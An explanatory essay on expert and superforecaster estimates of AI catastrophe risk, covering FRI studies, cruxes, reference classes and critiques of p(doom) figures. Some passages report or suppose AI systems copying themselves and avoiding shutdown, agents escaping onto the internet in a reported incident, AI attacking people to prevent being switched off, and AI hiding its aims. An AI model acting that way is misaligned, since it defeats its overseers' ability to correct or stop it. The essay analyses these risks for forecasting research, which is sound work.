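Suppose two experts with this estimate both put the risk at 1 percent if progress is rapid and people can still correct errors in time. If the first expert sees a 50 percent chance that people can't correct errors in time under rapid progress, the estimate implies a 9 percent risk without correction. If the second sees only a 10 percent chance of that, the implied risk is 41 percent. Both would give FRI the same answer, although the second thinks uncorrected AI is more than four times as dangerous as the first does.

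The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that a panel can answer this kind of question. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities, and how it would change if developers and others adopted certain safeguards. A panel on AI catastrophe could likewise assume rapid progress and compare a world in which people repair serious errors within weeks with one in which repairs come too late.

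## Why do other expert forecasters give much lower numbers?

In the 2022 tournament, months of discussion with experts hardly changed the superforecasters' low estimates. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never seen the arguments before and had too little time to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. FRI tested this idea in April and May 2023 by bringing together people who disagreed strongly about AI and giving them eight weeks to discuss that one subject.

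### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put it above 10 percent. FRI chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups is a poor measure of how far superforecasters and experts disagree in general.

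Everyone in this study estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not count.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The two groups argued in writing on a forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,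 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected, which made them more hopeful that people would correct mistakes in time. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely.

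Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had said for itself. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that humanity survives only if many things go right. Soares also holds this view.

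Such stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed one of 13 such projects. About 34 percent said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. The survey left out anyone whose collaboration broke down.

### How the groups differ on longer horizons

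The two groups nearly agreed about when AI will become powerful. The median estimate of the chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned participants. But the groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

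Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median probability that at least one would happen was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Some of this agreement comes from the longer period and some from the milder outcomes, but the two medians don't show how much each contributes.

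A sceptic in this study could expect AI to go badly wrong eventually. Several sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high, and one said that a 1 percent risk is high.

### "Powerful AI will arrive slowly"

The sceptics expected very capable AI this century, so their doubts were mostly about how soon it could overpower people. They argued that AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities, and that some tasks would still need humans for a long time. One sceptic, under the alias James, said that it would take time to build a superintelligence, more time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. According to Hadshar, teams in the tournament also argued that larger models might stop bringing better results and that people have a poor record of predicting advanced AI.

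The concerned side replied that the poor record is no reason to expect delay, because recent progress had been faster than predicted. They also thought AI systems might improve themselves, which would shorten all of James's stages at once.

The sceptics' confidence depends partly on when they expect AI to arrive, but most of it comes from something else. When the tournament superforecasters assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose only to 1 percent. It should have risen much more if slow arrival were their main reason.

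### "People will respond to visible harm"

James thought AI experts underestimated both how many safeguards people would build and how much imperfect safeguards can help. Tournament teams expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because giving AI control of them would look risky. They also expected regulation to work and AI systems to help with safety research.

The concerned side answered that people will hand critical systems to AI because it runs them more efficiently. Competition gives companies and governments reasons to hurry, and one participant complained that the leading labs were already skipping simple precautions. If AI advances very fast, people may get only a few attempts to make it safe.

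The sceptics' forecasts fit this argument less well than expected. They gave a 10 percent chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80 percent. But on another question about AI regulation, the sceptics gave 50 percent and the concerned group 36. The sceptics may have thought a testing law unlikely because they expected AI to do too little harm by 2030 to prompt one.

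### "Killing everyone is physically hard"

Some tournament teams argued that an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting down the millions of people who live in very remote places. They added that people would defend themselves, and that AI could help defenders as well as attackers.

Teams on the other side listed ways it might happen, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has invented yet. An AI system would need to succeed only once. It could also kill people without setting out to, by using up resources they need, cooling the planet to suit itself, or fighting other AI systems with humans caught in between.

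Rosenberg and colleagues' participants also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period. This outcome doesn't require AI to reach the last survivors. The sceptics' median was 1 percent, roughly ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's was 32 percent. The difficulty of killing everyone therefore explains a good part of the sceptics' very low numbers, but the groups' estimates for this less extreme outcome still differ by a factor of 32. The argument that killing everyone is difficult also doesn't apply to a takeover in which AI systems leave people alive.

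Many sceptics doubted that AI would want to harm people. Tournament teams suggested that it might look for resources in space. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and preserve themselves, because both help with almost any goal. A system that expected people to switch it off might attack them first.

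### "New technologies have rarely ended civilisations"

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started instead from the precedent of humans, whose arrival drove many large mammals extinct.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whose approach was better. One pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there can't be historical evidence for it. Another agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. This reply has some force, but those forecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years.

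Both groups used reference classes, sets of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. Superforecasters typically start from how often an outcome occurred in such a set and then adjust. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI and worked out what each implies about human extinction over fifty years.

| Past events counted | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
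|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a far more capable species arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions, none of which ended humanity | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date, and the chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

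The average for species is more than a thousand times the average for known extinction threats. A forecaster who compares AI to the arrival of humans will start near the concerned group's figures, while one who compares it to an asteroid will start below the median sceptic's. Different ways of combining the reference classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The count can change a great deal even within one class. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff needs a formula that doesn't simply return zero. With the starting assumption used for inventions, *n* harmless cases leave an estimate of

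0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The estimate depends on how a forecaster groups past inventions. Counting about 80 inventions separately gives an estimate of 0.6 percent, while sorting the same inventions into about seven broad categories gives 6 percent.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a class that suits it. Yudkowsky has complained that people use reference classes to end conversations. Freitas-Groff treats them as a starting point, and thinks it is useful to see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50 percent. But they suggest that AI would control, on average, about 16 to 26 percent of the resources people now have, so a low starting estimate for extinction is compatible with a much higher one for loss of control.

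The classes also differ in how much correction was possible. People could usually improve an invention after it failed, but mammoths could do nothing about human hunters. The record of inventions is therefore a poor guide to P(C|N), the chance of catastrophe without timely correction. The record of extinct species is closer to that case, but mammoths could not prevent humans from arriving, whereas people can choose not to build AI.

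### Which of these reasons depend on correction?

Slow progress, public alarm, regulation and help from AI systems all make it more likely that people will correct mistakes in time. A forecaster who relies on these reasons has a low P(N) but could still think uncorrected AI extremely dangerous. The difficulty of killing everyone and the doubt that AI would want to are reasons for a low P(C|N), because they would still apply if nobody noticed or repaired anything.

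Like Ada and Cleo, two sceptics with the same total could therefore react very differently to evidence that correction will be absent.

For one question in the 2023 study, the sceptics assumed that by 2030 AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose to only 1.3 percent. Such events would mean that people had failed to correct a serious problem at least once, so the answer is some evidence of how dangerous the sceptics think uncorrected AI would be. It isn't conclusive, because a sceptic might also expect the events to provoke a powerful response.

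The concerned group gave very different answers to two versions of this question. When they spent about ten minutes on it, the deaths raised their median to 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a more detailed version, their median was 17 percent, below where they had started. The different wording may explain the gap, or they may have used the extra time to give more weight to what people would do after such a warning.

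### How the study measured a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They kept the most promising, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the estimate for existential catastrophe had to be if the event did not happen.

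A good crux needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect. In the study's example, Alice puts existential catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens her estimate will go up to 28 percent, and otherwise it will fall to 15.7. The two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

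On average she expects her estimate to move by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who would put the risk at 3 percent whether or not a deadly cyberattack occurred. The question therefore has no value for her, however frightening the attack would be.

Percentage points make small probabilities look unimportant, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent may matter more than one from 15 to 18. The study therefore used a logarithmic measure of uncertainty,

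H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50 percent. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer can be expected to reduce H. For Alice it is about 2 percent of what she would gain from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen. That was enough to match the concerned group's better cruxes.

Even for participants' own best questions, the median value was only 5.3 percent of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5 percent among the sceptics. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10 percent chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1 percent.

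Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests before deployment. The most valuable short-term question for each group was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Christiano is one of the five, and his warnings have since become more urgent.

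### The strongest short-term crux and where it stands in 2026

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". A version of this question was the best way to reduce disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

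Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9. They start 22.7 points apart.

| Answer | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives a yes a 15 percent chance and Yael gives it 31.5. The study combines these into 22 percent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux in the study would thus remove about one point of a gap of nearly 23. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they subtracted a percentage from their logarithmic scale.)

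Blake hardly moves in either case. The gap narrows only because a no, which both consider more likely, would reassure Yael. If we use her own 31.5 percent probability of a yes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because on average she doesn't expect the answer to reassure her. In such a dispute, each side expects the gap to narrow mainly because it expects the other side to be surprised.

The question is still open in 2026. METR investigated what agents did in one incident, the Hugging Face attack, which is different from concluding that models have all three abilities. Still, the agents' escape onto the internet makes a yes by 2030 look more likely than the median sceptic's estimate of 1 percent. A yes might not settle much, though. James pointed out that models could have the three abilities only very weakly, and that the finding would lead people to work harder on safeguards.

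Another of the study's questions, which may already have an answer, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that had sought power and cost at least $10 million to develop. The median sceptic gave this a 5 percent chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 30 percent. OpenAI shut down the model family behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and whether that counts depends mostly on whether the agents' behaviour was power-seeking. If it does count, the forecasts from 2023 imply that the median probability of catastrophe should rise to 0.2 percent among the sceptics and 30 percent among the concerned group, which would widen the gap between them.

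### Better questions from conditional trees

The 2023 participants may have missed the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for cruxes more systematically by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would considerably change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. They could then name further events, assuming the first had occurred, to form a branching tree.

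McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, judged how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025, meaning chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in forty). For questions with later dates the ratio was eleven, but this was not statistically significant.

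The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody selected those questions for how much we could learn from them about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that eight forecasters is a very small sample and that the interviews took a lot of work.

For the superforecasters, the winning question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would respond ineffectively. Its value was 6.3 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best platform question, which was about success in aligning superintelligence. The second-ranked question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would take away important freedoms from many people in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1 percent of the population for over a year. The superforecasters cared more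 about concrete harm than about alignment research, and harm that people failed to correct would have alarmed them most.

### Have the reasons changed by 2026?

Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expert panel wrote short explanations of their answers in May and June 2026. Most of them had not taken part in the 2023 study, so a difference between the two sets of answers would not show that anyone had changed their mind. According to FRI, some of those who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity expected earlier disasters to lead to protective rules. Sceptics made the same argument in 2022 and 2023.

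The expectation that advanced AI will arrive slowly is a weaker reason for low estimates than it used to be. Even in the panel's rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at only 10 percent. Forecasters who expect such rapid progress and still give a low number need another reason for it.

The panel expected plenty of warning. Assuming AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

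The forecasters disagreed about how soon governments would act. Those who expected an early restriction on the release of an AI system took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. They also pointed to European Union powers due to take effect in August 2026. Others expected voluntary restraint by companies to replace government action, and thought that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restriction on release because both models were already out, but it shows that a government can act quickly against a model in use.

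A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about sixteen million times as many people as one that kills 50. The forecasters who rely on warnings expect a disaster between those two sizes to force a response, and to come early enough for the response to work.

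## How far can any of these probabilities be trusted?

Forecasters, much like engineers, learn from their mistakes by checking their predictions against what happens and adjusting their methods. Rain forecasters can do this every day, but the only result available to someone forecasting human extinction is that it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose Dana gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, Emil gives it 1 percent, and we consider them equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, Dana had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and Emil 99 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, multiplies the odds in Emil's favour by

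0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

Our confidence in Emil rises from 50 percent to about 52. It would take about 24 decades without a catastrophe for the odds to reach ten to one in Emil's favour. A catastrophe would immediately move the odds ten to one in Dana's favour, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

Ordinary forecasters can settle such a dispute because they answer many questions. If Dana and Emil disagreed in the same way about a hundred unrelated events and only one of them happened, the odds would favour Emil by more than a thousand to one.

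High probabilities with short deadlines are easier to test. If three years passed without extinction, the odds favoring Marcus Williams's 70 percent forecast over a 1 percent forecast would fall by a factor of 3.3. But his forecast assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it no longer applies if either happens. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction applies only once someone builds superintelligence, so years without catastrophe before then wouldn't count against it.

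### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that forecasts of extinction may be useful to academics and private companies, but argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and find that none works for AI.

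A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates are accurate enough to run a business, although they might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers the insurers count. Political events are harder because there may be no past cases. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to other broken agreements or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think every comparison is too remote, because we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff got a very wide range of results from such comparisons, which supports this view.

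A tested theory could take the place of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Scientists also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need. Most are based on the assumption that it would need about as much as a human brain, which is far less certain than the physics of asteroids. The estimates also don't address loss of control.

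That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. In their written explanations, participants mostly speculated about what AI might do, as a layperson would. AI researchers disagree just as widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of them gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but the experts haven't reached one on this question.

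Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they call the latest estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They want policymakers to understand that nobody has validated the methods behind these estimates. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

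This is a good argument against trusting the estimates, but it doesn't show that they are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they are, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They deliberately leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A commenter on the essay replied that the uncertainty applies to their own claims too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it.

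They also argue that scoring rules encourage high answers. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who gives zero to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. This gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose a figure from the upper part of their range. But that figure may be correct. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent should report the ordinary average, about 0.5 percent, for the same reason as with the two bags of balls.

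### Could a long record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a record of accurate forecasts may not be reason enough to trust numbers that forecasters can't explain. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make about a trillion.

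These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the cautious one said 1 percent. On 1,500 such questions, the cautious forecaster would predict 15 events, and only seven or eight would happen. The better forecaster would then get the better logarithmic score about 95 percent of the time. Detecting a gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to one-in-a-million events, their figure would look doubtful after 300 unrelated questions on which nothing happened.

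Over time, a tournament organiser could find out which forecasters exaggerate small risks in general. But the 2022 tournament had only 172 questions of all kinds, and a forecaster who judges floods and bank failures well might still misjudge AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who predicted, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also warns that superforecasters' skill in one field does not necessarily carry over to another, and that specialists often forecast poorly even in their own field.

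### Deciding without a reliable number

A common reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. It is worth buying if

0.5 × p × $100 trillion > $10 billion

which means if p, the chance of catastrophe, is above 0.02 percent. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. The median superforecaster in 2022 put catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent, so both would buy. If the measure cost $2 trillion, the threshold would be 4 percent, and they would disagree. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for cheap precautions but not for very expensive ones.

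*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus in reply to the 2024 essay, adds that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who accurately predicts AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that policymakers can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and set them aside.

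Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. In May 2026 they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, for resilience, by which they mean building defences throughout society. They oppose "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what others might do with their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked for policies that also help if the risk is high. Better defences against hackers would make little difference if a superintelligent system could overpower everyone, so choosing resilience alone also relies on a judgement that this danger is small.

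A low forecast can be a bad reason to do nothing, because the forecaster may already have assumed that people will act. Another reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but they would still have to deflect it. This reader thought the problem made probabilities useless for AI, since companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development and nobody can say what "no action" would look like. Some of Hanania's readers likewise suspected that many optimists expect governments to restrict AI. Forecasters can avoid much of this confusion by giving one probability of catastrophe if people correct errors in time and another if they don't.

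Even a good estimate may be of little use to the people who receive it. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. Harford describes a large mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them choose what to build. Similarly, an accurate probability of catastrophe would not show engineers which fault to look for.

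### Testing forecasters on smaller harms

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true, so Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters. The AIRO dashboard covers AI-caused disasters that kill at least a thousand people or cost at least a billion pounds. People can observe the smaller of these and might learn something from them about larger ones.

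Such events can help show which forecasters are right only if the forecasters gave them different probabilities. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the probabilities were close, with superforecasters giving 70 percent and experts 62 percent to a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050. If one happens, the odds will shift toward the superforecasters by a factor of 0.70 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.1, no more than they shifted between Dana and Emil after ten quiet years.

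The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that small harms from AI can tell us much about the risk of extinction. AI has killed too few people to establish a trend, and a trend would probably imply a very low risk. It would also describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, but a car crash caused by faulty software and an AI takeover may have completely different causes. A decade with little harm could also mean that AI systems were hiding their aims.

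### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that then occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

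| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

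Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability the superforecasters gave it. The same advances in AI probably produced all four results, so they should count as little more than one surprise. If the results had been unrelated, these ratios would have multiplied to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress.

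In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a disagreement over how to explain such misses, which have continued every year. Some specialists think forecasters made one large mistake about AI between 2022 and 2026, which shows up in every question because AI's abilities rise together. They expect forecasts to improve. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method, starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, doesn't work for AI. It has done worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the idea that AI models improve regularly as developers make them larger.

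The experts' advantage on AI did not make them more accurate overall. Both they and the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did much better than a sample of the educated public.

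Individual participants could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend continues. Many questions favoured these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did no better than extending the trend.

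The Forecasting Research Institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were good at predicting other people's opinions had tended to give lower estimates, but those who were good at predicting events had not. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the high ones. Three years of results on 38 questions might be too little to reveal a modest relationship.

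More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the odds would shift towards the experts by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, they would shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

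### What underestimating progress implies about risk

Forecasters who expect AI to advance slowly also expect people to have time to correct mistakes. If they are wrong about the speed, their estimate of P(N), the chance that correction will be absent, is probably too low. Their estimate of what happens once AI becomes very capable could still be right.

The four misses in the table are also about test scores, which can rise much faster than AI's effects on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, but they don't think such exams can even show whether AI will replace workers.

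The misses are still a reason to be less confident in low estimates of catastrophe. Many sceptics also start from history when they estimate the risk, and if that method fails for AI progress, it may fail for AI risk too. But the misses don't show how much higher the estimates should be, because nobody has tested the alternative on catastrophes either.

P(C|N), the chance of catastrophe if correction is absent, is also harder to trust because it is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about causes. If a recession makes voters turn to the opposition, the economy will probably be bad after the opposition wins, even if the new government does nothing to harm it. Similarly,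 a world where nobody corrects errors in time probably also has reckless companies and rapid progress. Giving that world a faster way to repair faults might therefore reduce the risk by less than the gap between P(C|N) and P(C|not N) suggests.

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the difference using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with history.

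### Complaints from the tournament's participants

When Alexander reported in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts and superforecasters had failed to agree, several participants offered explanations.

One participant, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one. This participant thought the discussion was barely better than ordinary internet argument and estimated that only about a third of the team had joined in. One teammate believed that humanity could not end unless God decided it. Another participant thought hard about the first round, lost interest when nobody on the team started a discussion, and dropped out. A biology expert had little to contribute on AI and went along with the other forecasts. The same expert struggled to persuade superforecasters about engineered diseases, partly because the tournament restricted the sharing of dangerous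 information.

Critics often complain that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. But a participant who also took part in the 2023 follow-up study complained that most of the worried participants understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with the best criticisms of their views.

These are a handful of people who chose to comment, and their teams may not have been typical. If many participants copied their teammates, the medians reflect far fewer independent opinions than there were forecasters. But lack of effort doesn't explain the sceptics' low estimates, since the sceptics in the follow-up study spent eight weeks on AI alone and hardly changed their minds.

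Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read them. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a good record on AI timelines shows

Some of the people who worry most about AI have good records of forecasting its progress, which the tournament's forecasters got wrong. Greenblatt's forecasts of AI progress ranked second among 413 entries, and Kokotajlo has expected rapid progress for years. Such a record is better evidence than a record on elections or oil prices when judging predictions of how soon AI will reach a given ability.

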